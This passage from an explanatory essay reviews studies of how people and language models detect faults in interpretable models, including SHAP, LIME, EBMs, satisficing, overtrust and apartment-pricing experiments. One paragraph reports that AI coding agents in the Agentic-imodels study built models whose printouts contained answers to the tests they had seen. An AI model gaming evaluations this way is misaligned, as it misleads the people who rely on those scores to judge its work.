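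With SHAP and 1,000 people, the algorithm got everything right and the crowd workers got two-thirds right. The plots contained the signal, so the workers' errors came from how the plots displayed it or how the workers read them. With LIME, the algorithm got only 75.9 per cent right, so better instructions or more careful workers probably would not have helped much. Chen and colleagues recommend running such simulations before a user study to weed out explanations that are unlikely to help. They warn against using the algorithm's accuracy to predict people's, since complicated displays do not hinder the algorithm.

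A low score for the algorithm is weaker evidence than a high one, because a different algorithm might have found the signal. When Chen and colleagues joined the records end to end instead of adding them up, accuracy with SHAP and 100 people dropped from 99.8 to 57.9 per cent, and it recovered only when they supplied 4.5 times as much training data. If they had tested only the joined records, without the extra data, they might have concluded that SHAP was useless for this fault.

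The strength of the fault also matters. When only 10 per cent of high earners were moved to age 38, the algorithm averaged 82 per cent with SHAP and 75 per cent with the GAM, and its results varied widely between runs. The crowd workers apparently saw the 30 per cent version. In the made-up population, that version multiplies the odds of a high income at 38 by thirteen, while the 10 per cent version multiplies them by five.

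Chen and colleagues also simulated the redundant-features fault but did not test it on people. When nearly all the records contained the duplicated information, the algorithm detected the fault 99.7 per cent of the time from SHAP values, but only about 72 per cent of the time from the GAM, with large differences between runs. The low human detection rate for this fault in 2020 may therefore have been due more to the GAM's scores than to the people reading them.

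### Did lay readers do better than data scientists?

Crowd workers using SHAP were right 67 per cent of the time, and four of 11 data scientists (36 per cent) noticed the same fault, but the two figures measure different things.

| | Data scientists, 2020 | Crowd workers, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How does age relate to income? | Does this system have a bug? |
| Answer | Open, with credit for any doubt | Yes or no |
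| Models seen | One, with the fault | 30, about half with the fault |
| Feedback | None | During 15 practice questions |
| Score from guessing | Not defined | 50% |

The simplest correction is for guessing. If a share $k$ of the workers always know the answer and the rest toss a coin, the proportion of correct answers is

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad k = 2p - 1$$

This gives 35 per cent for SHAP, almost the same as the data scientists' 36 per cent, and 29 per cent for the GAM. However, the interval for SHAP is wide, from 12 to 58 per cent.

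The spread of individual scores suggests that the SHAP group, more than the GAM group, was a mixture of people who guessed and people who knew the answers. Pure guessing on 15 questions would produce a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, and such a mixture would produce about 26. The SHAP workers had a standard deviation of 27. (The paper labels this figure a standard error, but it matches the published intervals only if it is a standard deviation.) The GAM workers had a standard deviation of about 16, which suggests that many of them were slightly better than chance and few had mastered the task.

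Even the workers who mastered the task had learned something narrower than error detection, because only one kind of fault appeared and the feedback told them which plots had it. A worker could learn to answer "yes" to a spike without knowing why a spike is suspicious, and would presumably have learned the opposite rule just as easily if the feedback had been reversed. The workers could also compare faulty plots with sound ones, whereas the data scientists saw a single age curve and had to decide for themselves that it needed explaining. However, the data scientists were scored leniently, which made it easier for them to succeed.

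The wording of the instructions also affected workers' answers. In a pilot for the furniture experiment, Chen and colleagues explained that a positive score meant a measurement contributed to a high price. Several workers used this as a strategy, answering that a longer piece would cost more whenever the score for length was positive. The researchers shortened the explanation so that workers would learn from the feedback instead.

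### GPT-4 reads the pneumonia graphs

The algorithm in the simulation needed hundreds of labelled examples of one fault. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, needs no such training and already contains a great deal of medical knowledge. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023), Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, including Caruana and Nori, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to look for faults in an EBM trained on the pneumonia records.

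GPT-4 received each graph as text listing the curve's height and confidence interval for each range of values. For ages 18 to 50.5, for example, the height was −0.467. The whole model was too long for GPT-4 to process at once, so the researchers asked it to summarize each graph separately and then give an overview of the summaries. They told it to look for anything abnormal or surprising.

*Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) measured how well GPT-4 could read such lists. GPT-4 gave the correct height at a random point 64 times out of 75, while the older GPT-3.5 did so only three times. GPT-4 also found the largest jump in 27 of 31 graphs. It recognised 11 of 12 monotonic curves but mislabelled nine of 50 others as monotonic, most of which were nearly monotonic. So GPT-4 could probably have located a spike like the one at age 38, but none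 of these studies tested it on that error.

Understanding what the heights mean was harder. When Lengerich and colleagues asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old patient, GPT-4 found the right height, 0.29, converted it from log-odds and answered 57.2 per cent. The researchers marked this as correct. But 0.29 is only the contribution of age, and a prediction also includes the model's constant. With the 2015 baseline of −2.197 and every other term at zero, the risk is

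$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.907}} \approx 12.9\%$$

Many participants in the 2020 survey had made a similar mistake when they took the score axis to show the model's prediction.

GPT-4 listed six graphs as the most surprising: heart rate, systolic blood pressure, albumin, immature white blood cells, creatinine and sodium. Some were reasonable choices. For instance, the predicted risk fell at heart rates of 170 to 200 and at high levels of creatinine, which usually indicate failing kidneys. A clinician rated GPT-4's comment on creatinine as accurate and potentially useful.

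The entry on blood pressure looks like a false alarm. GPT-4 found it strange that risk fell as blood pressure rose, but low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in severe infections. (The label is interesting for another reason. It says systolic, like the 1997 list of variables, which makes it more likely that the "diastolic" in the 2015 paper was a mistake.)

With sodium, GPT-4 noticed an odd part of the curve but probably gave the wrong reason. It suggested that risk was low between 0 and 110 because doctors treat severe sodium deficiency aggressively, an explanation much like the one about asthma. But the data had a real missing-value problem. The database stored normal and unrecorded values as zero, so most patients in that range probably had normal sodium or no recorded value.

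Asthma is not on the list, even though GPT-4 was working from the same records in which Caruana and colleagues had found the asthma effect. The published example is therefore not evidence that a language model can rediscover that effect.

### Reading the graph or remembering the story

If a language model did flag asthma, it would be hard to know why. The pneumonia records have never been public, but papers and talks about them have, and language models learn from such texts. To catch the error, a reader has to know both what the graph shows and what it ought to show. Doctors and language models alike can only learn what it ought to show from outside the graph. But the published accounts of the asthma error also describe what the graph shows, so a language model could flag the error without reading the graph.

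Lengerich and colleagues demonstrated the risk by asking GPT-3.5 what was surprising about a GAM of pneumonia deaths without giving it any model. It listed five surprises with explanations, including that smokers died less often than non-smokers. Asked the same question, GPT-4 replied that it had no graph to look at. The paper also published GPT-4's own list of six surprises, so a newer language model might now reproduce those from its training data too.

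A test could change the graphs to see whether a reader is reading them or answering from memory. The table shows what two idealised readers would flag as a serious disease that lowers risk.

| Graphs supplied | Someone who reads them flags | Someone who remembers the story flags |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers risk | Asthma | Asthma |
| Asthma raises risk | Nothing | Asthma |
| Asthma raises risk, cancer lowers it | Cancer | Asthma |
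| None | Nothing | Asthma |

The altered graphs, unlike the original, can be used to test whether the language model is reading the graph or recalling the asthma example from memory. A simple score is the rate at which the language model flags asthma when the graph shows it lowering risk, minus the rate when the graph shows it raising risk. A language model that reads the graph perfectly scores 1, and one that relies only on memory scores 0. The version with cancer also tests whether the language model can find the same fault in a less well-known example.

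Bordt and colleagues ran a similar test on another well-known example, a GAM of survival on the *Titanic*, in which they swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 correctly reported that being male now raised the chance of survival, and called this counterintuitive. It also described what the graphs showed when the researchers inverted a model of iris flowers. These two examples don't show how often GPT-4 would succeed, and Bordt and colleagues call the evidence "far from conclusive".

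Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, trained models on synthetic data, which removes the problem of memory. They gave a language model, usually GPT-4o, only the printed text of each model and asked it to predict outputs, rank features or work out which input would produce a given output. The language model passed 49 per cent of 157 tests when given a printed EBM. Singh and colleagues found that long printouts were the hardest to use, and an EBM's printout grows with its data.

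They also had AI coding agents design models with printouts that were easier to use, and one of these, a GAM called SmartAdditive, reached 69 per cent. It prints a single weight for any curve that is nearly straight and a short table for the others. But some of the other models scored well only because their printouts contained answers to tests the agents had seen. Another, HingeEBM, prints a simplified slope but predicts with a more detailed curve, so its printout could leave out the kind of narrow spike that someone looking for errors needs to see. None of the 157 tests required the reader to judge whether a model was faulty.

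In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted faults in models and compared the results with those from sound models. They trained eight models, two of them EBMs, on records from an international stroke trial, and made three faulty copies of each. Each faulty copy understated the risk for a group of patients, had a sudden step in risk, or reversed the effect of a risk factor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined every model three times, without graphs, by submitting invented patients and studying the predictions.

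GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs, including all 18 runs on faulty EBMs. It caught the reversed risk factors, the faults most similar to the asthma effect, in 21 of 24 runs. All three misses were on the model with the weakest reversed effect. In one EBM, old age lowered the predicted risk of death. GPT-6 Astra could not have learned this from published work on stroke, so it must have learned it from the predictions.

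The prompt did not mention planted faults, but it described the three kinds of problem to look for, which is more help than the data scientists got in 2020. Liu and Yang wrote a short program to detect these faults. It used a list of established risk factors and found all 24.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, an average of 22.5 per run for the EBMs. Across all the models, 60 per cent of the checkable reports failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failures described real steps that were too small to count, but 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model. In faulty models the planted fault nearly always came first on the list, which would help a hospital decide what to investigate. But 21 of the 24 runs on sound models also produced a list, and in 11 of those the first problem was one Liu and Yang could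 not find.

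## Experiments on why readers trust explanations too much

In the crowd experiment, an algorithm could find the planted fault from the SHAP plots every time, but people reading the same plots were right only two-thirds of the time. Most of the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed in 2020 also accepted a spike that a quick count would have exposed. Three experiments suggest different reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. Readers may stop once an answer seems good enough, they may feel that they understand more than they do, or they may read a chart correctly and then draw conclusions it does not support.

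### Stopping at a good-enough answer

In 2024 Kaur and colleagues tested whether ready-made charts encourage people who work with machine learning to satisfice. Satisficing is the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing by a rule of thumb instead of comparing every option, as when someone ordering from a food app picks a popular dish. It saves effort and often works well, but it fails when the rule of thumb is wrong.

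The 119 participants had practised machine learning for 40 months on average, and each received a flat 25 dollars. They all worked in an online notebook with the census income data, which contained two of the faults from 2020: the false ages of 38 and the duplicate education columns. The control group had a boosted-tree model without ready-made explanations. Two groups had static charts; one saw an EBM's own charts, and the other saw SHAP charts. Another two groups had interactive tools that let them change a person's features and see the new prediction. One used Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard with an EBM, and the other used Google's What-If Tool with a boosted-tree model and SHAP.

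Participants answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which ages were most likely to have a high income and which change would reverse a prediction.

| Group | People | Minutes | Effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59.2% |
| EBM charts | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44.2% |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42.4% |
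| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 40.9% |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 41.7% |

The control group took four to six times as long as the others and got significantly more answers right, scoring 17 percentage points higher than the SHAP group.

All four groups with tools scored between 41 and 44 per cent, only slightly above what random guessing would achieve. Guessing would score 40 per cent because two of the five options on every question counted as correct.

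The wrong options were designed to reveal satisficing. One matched what a glance at the chart suggested, one matched a common belief about income, and one matched neither. For example, one question showed the explanation for a person whom the model predicted to be a high earner. A reader might wrongly infer a low income from a glance at the chart, where the model's constant had a large negative bar, or from the common belief that people who have never married earn less. The published counts show how often each group chose such tempting answers.

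| Group | Correct | Tempting but wrong | Wrong without being tempting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Control | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| EBM charts | 44% | 46% | 10% |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 38% | 19% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 41% | 45% | 15% |
| What-If Tool | 42% | 42% | 17% |

The EBM group's results fit the theory, since its members made more errors than the control group, mostly by choosing tempting answers. The SHAP group's results fit it much less well. Its members chose tempting wrong answers only slightly more often than the control group did, and most of their extra errors came from choosing the option with no obvious appeal. Based on these counts, their answers are hard to distinguish from random choice.

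Kaur and colleagues stress that people who satisfice do not choose at random. They have some evidence against pure guessing, because the tempting wrong answers came more often from a glance at the chart than from beliefs about income. But some participants may have just clicked through the survey, and their flat payment gave them little reason not to.

The control group also had code for ranking the features and a link to software that explains single predictions. For the question about the high earner, its members could click on a hint to see the same kind of chart as the other groups. The experiment therefore compared people who received charts with people who had to fetch or make them. Far more of the control group read documentation and wrote their own code, which may be why they did better. Hints and effort alone cannot explain the result, because the groups with interactive tools used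 at least as many hints and reported slightly more effort, but did no better than the groups with static charts.

Kaur and colleagues tested only one remedy, interactivity. They had expected it to make people spend longer and think more carefully, but it did neither. One user of the What-If Tool complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles". This may reflect information overload, though the experiment did not vary the amount of detail separately from the rest of the tool.

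Experience with machine learning did not predict who would satisfice, but people who were less confident in their answers tended to be more accurate ($r = -0.25$), as did people who thought the data contained the two planted errors ($r = 0.30$). Participants rated how likely each error was after seeing it named in the survey, so these ratings do not show how many would have found the errors unprompted.

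### Understanding that shrinks when tested

Many people think they know how a bicycle works until they have to explain it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SHAP explanations create the same illusion in people without technical training.

The study had two runs, one with 40 people from a university mailing list, supervised over video, and one with 107 online workers who had at least an undergraduate degree. Participants played private lenders. A random forest had estimated each loan applicant's risk of default from seven features, such as credit history and number of dependents. A table showed 16 applicants, with cells shaded red where a feature raised the predicted risk and blue where it lowered it. Participants could look up the exact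 SHAP values, load other applicants, or invent one and see the prediction.

After each stage, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 meant they could name the features, 4 meant they understood which features mattered more than others, and 7 meant they also understood how much each value contributed and how features interacted.

| Stage | Supervised group | Online group |
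|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not included | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an account of how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output for new applicants | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

SHAP at first made the online group feel that they understood the model better. By the end, 72 per cent of the online group and 63 per cent of the supervised group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the SHAP table. The online group's final average was also lower than before they had seen any explanations.

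The test had eight questions. In six, participants had to place an applicant's predicted risk in one of five ranges, and in two they had to pick the riskiest or safest of three applicants. Guessing would give 1.87 correct answers on average. After studying the explanations, the supervised group got 2.85 right and the online group 2.66, about one more than by guessing.

They did badly on this test, but their ratings fell only when they saw the results. A person checking a model at work rarely gets such results, so they may never find out that their understanding is poor.

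The drop in ratings after participants saw their results is weak evidence of an illusion, because anyone who learns that they scored three out of eight may lower their rating. A rating of 4 was also compatible with a poor score, since a participant could know that credit history matters most but be unable to place a risk in the right range. The supervised group provides better evidence, because nearly half of its members lowered their rating after writing their account of the model, before anyone had scored them. But the same task had no significant effect on the online group's ratings, and that group spent less time on it.

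No group took the test after seeing only predictions, so the scores do not measure how much SHAP helped. Participants also did not rate their knowledge of plain facts for comparison. Earlier research had found that people overrate their knowledge of facts, such as the names of capital cities, less than their knowledge of how things work. If ratings of factual knowledge about the applicants had fallen just as much, the cause would be general overconfidence rather than anything about SHAP.

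Six participants in the supervised group thought aloud as they worked. They all realised that features interacted but often misjudged how much the interactions mattered. Some remembered the model as short rules. For instance, one noted that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk but missed that another feature, such as gender, also affected the prediction.

### Why a SHAP value does not answer "what if?"

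A SHAP value compares an applicant with the average, not with any particular alternative. One applicant in the loan study had three or more dependents, and the SHAP value for this was −7 percentage points. A reader might mistakenly infer from this value that the predicted risk would be 7 points higher if the applicant had no dependents.

To see the difference, suppose a model adds up its features' effects and a quarter of applicants fall into each row.

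| Dependents | SHAP value | Change in risk if our applicant had this number instead |
|---|---|---|
| None | −9 | −2 |
| One | +12 | +19 |
| Two | +4 | +11 |
| Three or more | −7 | 0 |

With no dependents, the applicant's predicted risk would fall by 2 points. No change to the number of dependents would raise it by exactly 7 points. The 7 is the average of the last column, which is the expected rise if the applicant had the same number of dependents as someone picked at random.

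In an additive model, the effect of changing a feature from $x$ to $x'$ is the difference between two SHAP values:

$$f(x') - f(x) = \phi(x') - \phi(x)$$

An explanation of one applicant gives only $\phi(x)$. To find $\phi(x')$, the reader has to look at another applicant, which the loan table allowed. But some of Chromik and colleagues' participants assumed that each extra dependent would push the risk in the same direction, and they called the model illogical when they found cases that broke this pattern. In a search for errors, their objection would be a false alarm if the curve was correct.

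When features interact, even comparing two SHAP values for a feature is not enough to show how much that feature changes the score. In the made-up risk score with extra points for feverish patients over 65, fever has a SHAP value of 2.5 for such a patient and −2.5 for a patient of the same age without a fever. The difference is 5, but without the fever the first patient's score would fall by 6, from 10 to 4. The remaining point is in the SHAP value of age, which falls from 3.5 to 2.5, so a reader who compares only the two fever values will miss it.

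Kaur and colleagues illustrate a similar mistake with a 37-year-old *Titanic* passenger who their model predicted would survive. Changing the age to 70 does not reverse the prediction, because the passenger was in first class. A reader might expect it to, since older passengers were less likely to survive. Lowering the fare from about 53 dollars to 10 does reverse the prediction.

The safest way to find out what a model would predict after a change to its input is to make the change and run the model again. The new prediction still doesn't show what the change would do in the real world. Changing "no asthma" to "asthma" would have lowered the predicted risk in the pneumonia model, but asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia.

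### Conclusions that the chart did not support

Readers also read too much into explanation formats other than SHAP. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of two simple glass-box models, a logistic regression and a decision tree. The models predicted the risk of a chronic disease from seven features, including age, glucose and body mass index. The 200 participants lived in the United Kingdom, and four in five had little or no knowledge of machine learning.

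Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: the model itself, a bar chart of feature importance, a map showing how the prediction changed with two features, and a counterfactual. A counterfactual describes a small change to a person's data that would alter the prediction. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other, for which the right answer was "cannot infer".

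| Explanation | Correct on what it showed | What it left open | Correctly answered "cannot infer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-feature map | 85% | Whether these two features mattered most | about 24% |
| Importance chart | 68% | Whether raising a feature raised the risk | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | Whether the changed features mattered most | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | The combined effect of features | about 27% |

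The approximate figures are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients, and the same calculation reproduces the published percentages in the second column. Guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time, so participants did worse than chance on questions the explanation did not settle, with every format except the counterfactual.

The findings on the importance chart are the most relevant to catching errors, because its bars don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. One statement claimed that, according to the model, higher body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. About four in five participants judged statements of this kind true or false, although the chart didn't have the information needed to tell. Someone who assumes the expected direction would miss a reversed effect like the one for asthma.

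People who understood more of what the explanations showed were not significantly better at recognising what was missing. With the importance chart and the model itself, those who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who answered "cannot infer". However, some people may have chosen "cannot infer" because they were unsure, which would produce the same difference.

Participants were generally reluctant to answer "cannot infer", choosing it for fewer than two of the eight statements on average. By the estimates above, they gave this answer about 28 per cent of the time when it was right and 19 per cent when it was wrong. Some of the apparent overinterpretation may therefore come from participants feeling that a survey question should have a definite answer.

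Background knowledge is another possible cause. Many people know that a high body mass index is linked to diabetes, so participants may have answered from memory without misreading the chart. This would still be a problem for someone checking a model, but a clearer chart might not solve it.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easier to understand are also easier to misread. Their evidence is limited. They compared four formats, each with its own questions, and only the counterfactual differed significantly from the others on questions that the explanation left unanswered. The map was much easier to understand than the model itself but not significantly more misleading. They recommend stating what an explanation leaves out and combining complementary explanations, but they did not compare versions with and without a warning. The counterfactual produced the fewest unsupported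 conclusions, but only about half of the participants understood what it did show, so changing the format did not clearly solve the problem either.

### Predicting a model with SHAP or LIME

Before the main experiment in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) ran a trial using Boston housing prices. Participants relied on the meaning of labels such as "crime rate" and paid too little attention to the explanation, so the researchers renamed the five features F1 to F5. This gives a cleaner test of how well people read an explanation, but it also prevents them from using background knowledge to recognise an implausible model.

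The 46 participants had technical backgrounds, though most had never used explanation methods like these. Twenty-two saw SHAP explanations and 24 saw LIME explanations of a neural network that sorted homes into low, medium and high prices. They studied examples with explanations, then answered questions about new homes, including what the model would predict. A correct answer earned two points, a wrong answer lost a point, and "I do not know" scored zero.

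At first, the two groups were about equally good at predicting the model's output. But people understood SHAP's explanations significantly less well when the model was close to choosing a different price class. In these cases, a small mistake by the model can change a decision, so the explanations that are hardest to use may be the ones a reviewer needs most.

With both LIME and SHAP, participants predicted the model's outputs more accurately after seeing further examples, some of them homes the model had misclassified and others counterfactuals. Those with LIME then did better than those with SHAP. Jalali and colleagues had no group without explanations, so their experiment cannot show whether either method was better than seeing the predictions alone. It does suggest that people learn more about a model when they also see its mistakes.

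### Telling the three explanations apart

The results so far do not single out one cause. Some readers may stop exploring too early, but the loan study suggests that more time alone would not have been enough. The supervised group spent 9.8 minutes exploring the SHAP table and the online group 3.8, but the supervised group got only 0.19 more questions right, although its wrong answers were somewhat closer to the truth. The groups also differed in age and education, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of time.

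People who knowingly settle for a good-enough answer can still be unsure of it, but people with an illusion of understanding should be confident. In the 2024 experiment, participants with tools were more confident in their answers than the control group but less accurate. Some of those with static charts said the charts had quickly confirmed their understanding. They may have stopped early because they thought they already understood.

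The causes of overtrust may also differ between people. In a study by Naqvi and colleagues, experts were driven by efficiency and caution and sometimes stopped consulting SHAP early, which looks like satisficing. Novices were driven by curiosity and already studied the plots closely, but they believed them, so asking them to look for longer would probably not have made them more sceptical.

A better test would change one thing at a time and see who improves. The three explanations predict different results.

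| Change | If readers stop too early | If they overrate their understanding | If they read in too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for correct answers | They take longer and answer better | Little change, because they think they already understand | They read what is shown more carefully but still draw unsupported conclusions |
| Give a short test with results before the main task | Little change | They become less confident and check more | They improve only on points that the test covered |
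| State what the chart leaves out | Little change, because they skip the note | Little change | They draw fewer unsupported conclusions |

There is some evidence that payment affects over-reliance. Kaur and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Helena Vasconcelos and others in which people solved mazes with help from an AI system. Changes to the payment and the difficulty of the explanations reduced over-reliance. This result may not apply to checking data, because a person can check a route through a maze by following it but can't confirm that the ages in a data set are real just by studying the age curve for longer.

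A warning or a discouraging test result could also make people suspicious of everything, so an experiment on error detection would have to include sound models as well as faulty ones.

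## Lay users correcting a linear model's apartment prices

Most of the experiments on overtrust compared displays that differed in several ways at once, so it was hard to tell what had misled people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues kept the apartments and prices the same and changed only how much of the model people could see. In their four experiments, published in final form in 2021, 3,800 people in the United States priced apartments with the help of a linear model. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses for each experiment. They expected people who could see the model's weights to be better at catching its large mistakes, but in three of the four experiments those people were worse.

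### One set of prices, five groups

The first experiment paid 1,250 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a flat $2.50 each. Everyone saw eight features of each apartment, such as its bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage and distance from the subway. Two groups had a model that used only bathrooms and square footage, and two had a model that used all eight features. Within each pair, one group saw the model's weights and the other saw only which features it used. A fifth group had no model.

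To make the two models agree, the researchers fitted the two-feature model first, then kept its constant and both weights when they added the other six features. They also rounded all prices to the nearest 100,000 dollars and chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price. The models explained 82 per cent of the variation in sale prices.

Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real sale price after each one. They then priced 12 more without feedback. For each one, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it and then gave their own estimate.

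The first ten test apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overpriced them because it adds 350,000 dollars for every bathroom. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for 649,000 dollars. The two-feature model priced it at 1.19 million. The other was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet:

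$$-260{,}000 + 3 \times 350{,}000 + 726 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}516{,}000$$

Participants saw this as $1.5 million. They always saw the odd apartments last, because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

### Predicting the model and following it

The table shows average results for the ten ordinary apartments, in thousands of dollars.

| Group | People | Error in guessing the model's price | Own estimate's distance from the model's price | Own estimate's distance from the sale price |
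|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | 248 | 132 | 155 | 233 |
| Eight features, weights visible | 247 | 261 | 164 | 248 |
| Two features, weights hidden | 247 | 206 | 144 | 232 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | 256 | 239 | 151 | 234 |
| No model | 252 | – | – | 331 |

These differences are easier to compare across experiments as effect sizes. Cohen's $d$ divides the difference between two group averages by the typical spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The paper gives $d$ only for participants' confidence in the model, but the other values follow from its test statistics and group sizes:

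$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its prices much more accurately than the other three groups ($d = 0.88$). Their average error was still 132,000 dollars, and calculating the price from the weights would have left an error of at most 50,000 dollars from rounding, so most of them evidently did not do the calculation. The group that saw all eight weights guessed worst, so seeing more of the model did not always help people predict its prices.

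The researchers had also expected people to follow a simple, visible model more closely on ordinary apartments than a complicated, hidden one. People instead followed the simple model slightly less, but the difference was not significant ($d = 0.06$). The model's prices were wrong by about 165,000 dollars on average, while people who had a model were wrong by between 232,000 and 248,000. Their adjustments made the prices less accurate, although they still did much better than people without a model.

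An appendix analysis that the main text does not discuss combines both models and compares visible weights with hidden ones. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the weights stayed about 12,000 dollars further from the model's price than people who did not ($d = 0.15$, $p = 0.016$). The effect is small and the researchers had not predicted it, but it means visible weights made people slightly less willing to follow the model where it was useful.

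### The apartment with three bathrooms

On the invented apartment, people who saw weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price.

| Group | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $1.48 million |
| Eight features, weights visible | $1.38 million |
| Two features, weights hidden | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $1.25 million |
| Model's price | $1.5 million |

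On average, people who saw the model's weights priced the apartment about 125,000 dollars higher than people who did not. But in the registered analysis, which used the absolute distance between a person's estimate and the model's price, the groups differed by only about 37,000 dollars ($d = 0.19$, $p = 0.003$).

The two figures differ because absolute distance ignores direction, so an estimate of 1.7 million counts as just as good a correction as 1.3 million. Let $D$ be the average amount by which a group's estimates fall below the model's price, and $U$ the average amount by which they rise above it, counting zero for people on the other side. A group's average estimate then lies $D - U$ below the model's price, and its average absolute distance is $D + U$. The gaps of 125,000 and 37,000 dollars give

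$$\text{gap in } D = \frac{125{,}000 + 37{,}000}{2} = 81{,}000, \qquad \text{gap in } U = \frac{125{,}000 - 37{,}000}{2} = 44{,}000$$

People who saw the model's weights lowered the price by about $81,000 less than people who did not, and raised it by about $44,000 more. The registered measure understates the harm because it counts those increases as corrections.

The same problem explains two seemingly conflicting results for the real apartment with two bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how far their estimates were from the model's price, and concluded that the groups were similarly able to correct it. Yet people who saw weights were significantly further from the true sale price ($d = 0.36$). If the model predicts 1.2 million and the apartment sold for 649,000, estimates of 1.0 and 1.4 million are equally far from the model's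 price, but the higher one is more than twice as far from the sale price. Distance from the sale price is therefore the better test of correction for this apartment, and it shows that visible weights did harm here too.

People with the two-feature model had a good reason to override it, since they could see that it did not use the number of bedrooms. Psychologists call this a broken-leg problem, after the example of a formula that predicts how often people go to the cinema. Even if the formula is excellent, anyone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person. Participants with the two-feature model did not use what they knew, and priced the three-bathroom apartment about $105,000 higher than those with the eight-feature model did.

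### Cheaper apartments

Most Americans are unfamiliar with New York prices, which might have made participants reluctant to correct the model. For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 750 new people and divided the prices and maintenance fees by ten to bring them close to the national median. This time they predicted in advance that people who saw the model's weights would correct it less.

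The main results were the same. The group with the visible two-feature model was again the best at guessing the model's prices ($d = 0.98$), and again followed the model no more closely on ordinary apartments than the group with the hidden eight-feature model did ($d = 0.06$). The average estimates for the three-bathroom apartment, which the model now priced at about 150,000 dollars, were in the same order as before. They were 146,000 and 136,000 dollars in the groups that saw the weights, and 132,000 and 122,000 dollars in the groups that didn't. On the registered measure, the effect was larger than in the first experiment ($d = 0.34$).

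Participants' confidence had earlier been slightly higher with the visible two-feature model than with the hidden eight-feature model, but this difference shrank from $d = 0.23$ to 0.07 and was no longer significant. People's stated confidence is therefore a poor predictor of whether they will correct a model.

### Estimating the price before seeing the model

The third experiment used the original New York prices and 1,000 new participants, who priced all 12 apartments before they learned that there would be a model. They then went through the apartments again, saw their first estimate and the model's price for each, and gave a final estimate. They no longer had to guess what the model would predict.

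The researchers collected all the first estimates in advance because some participants in a small trial had apparently learned the model's weights and used them to price the next apartment. People in that trial saw the model after each apartment, and those with the visible two-feature model began to give first estimates close to its prices before seeing them.

With the first estimates out of the way, visible weights no longer did any measurable harm.

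| Comparison | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible two-feature model guessed better than the other three | 0.88 | 0.98 | not asked |
| Visible two-feature model followed more closely than the hidden eight-feature model, ordinary apartments | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| Visible models corrected less than hidden ones, three-bathroom apartment | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

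The figures are values of $d$, and a minus sign means the difference went the other way. None of the values in the middle row is significant. The 0.01 is fairly precise, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.13 to 0.15, so it is hard to reconcile with the second experiment's 0.34. But it is based on absolute distance, which understated the harm in the first experiment, and the paper does not list the average estimates that would show whether it did so again.

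The appendix also suggests that showing the weights helped somewhat on ordinary apartments, because people who saw them moved further towards a model that was usually more accurate than they were. Weight of advice averaged 0.64 in both groups that saw the weights, compared with 0.55 and 0.60 in the groups that did not ($d = 0.23$, $p = 0.001$). The main text reports only the narrower comparison between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one, which was not significant. The broader result was not a registered prediction and runs against the slight reluctance in the first experiment, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

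A fifth group saw the hidden model's prices labeled "Human Expert" and followed them about as closely as the group that knew the prices came from a model.

### Flagging the odd apartments

The fourth experiment tested whether people had overlooked the strange layouts. It went back to showing the model from the start, but didn't ask participants to guess the price the model would predict. All 800 participants saw the two-feature model, some with its weights and some without. After five ordinary apartments, they saw the three-bathroom apartment and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. These two came in random order, with an ordinary apartment between them.

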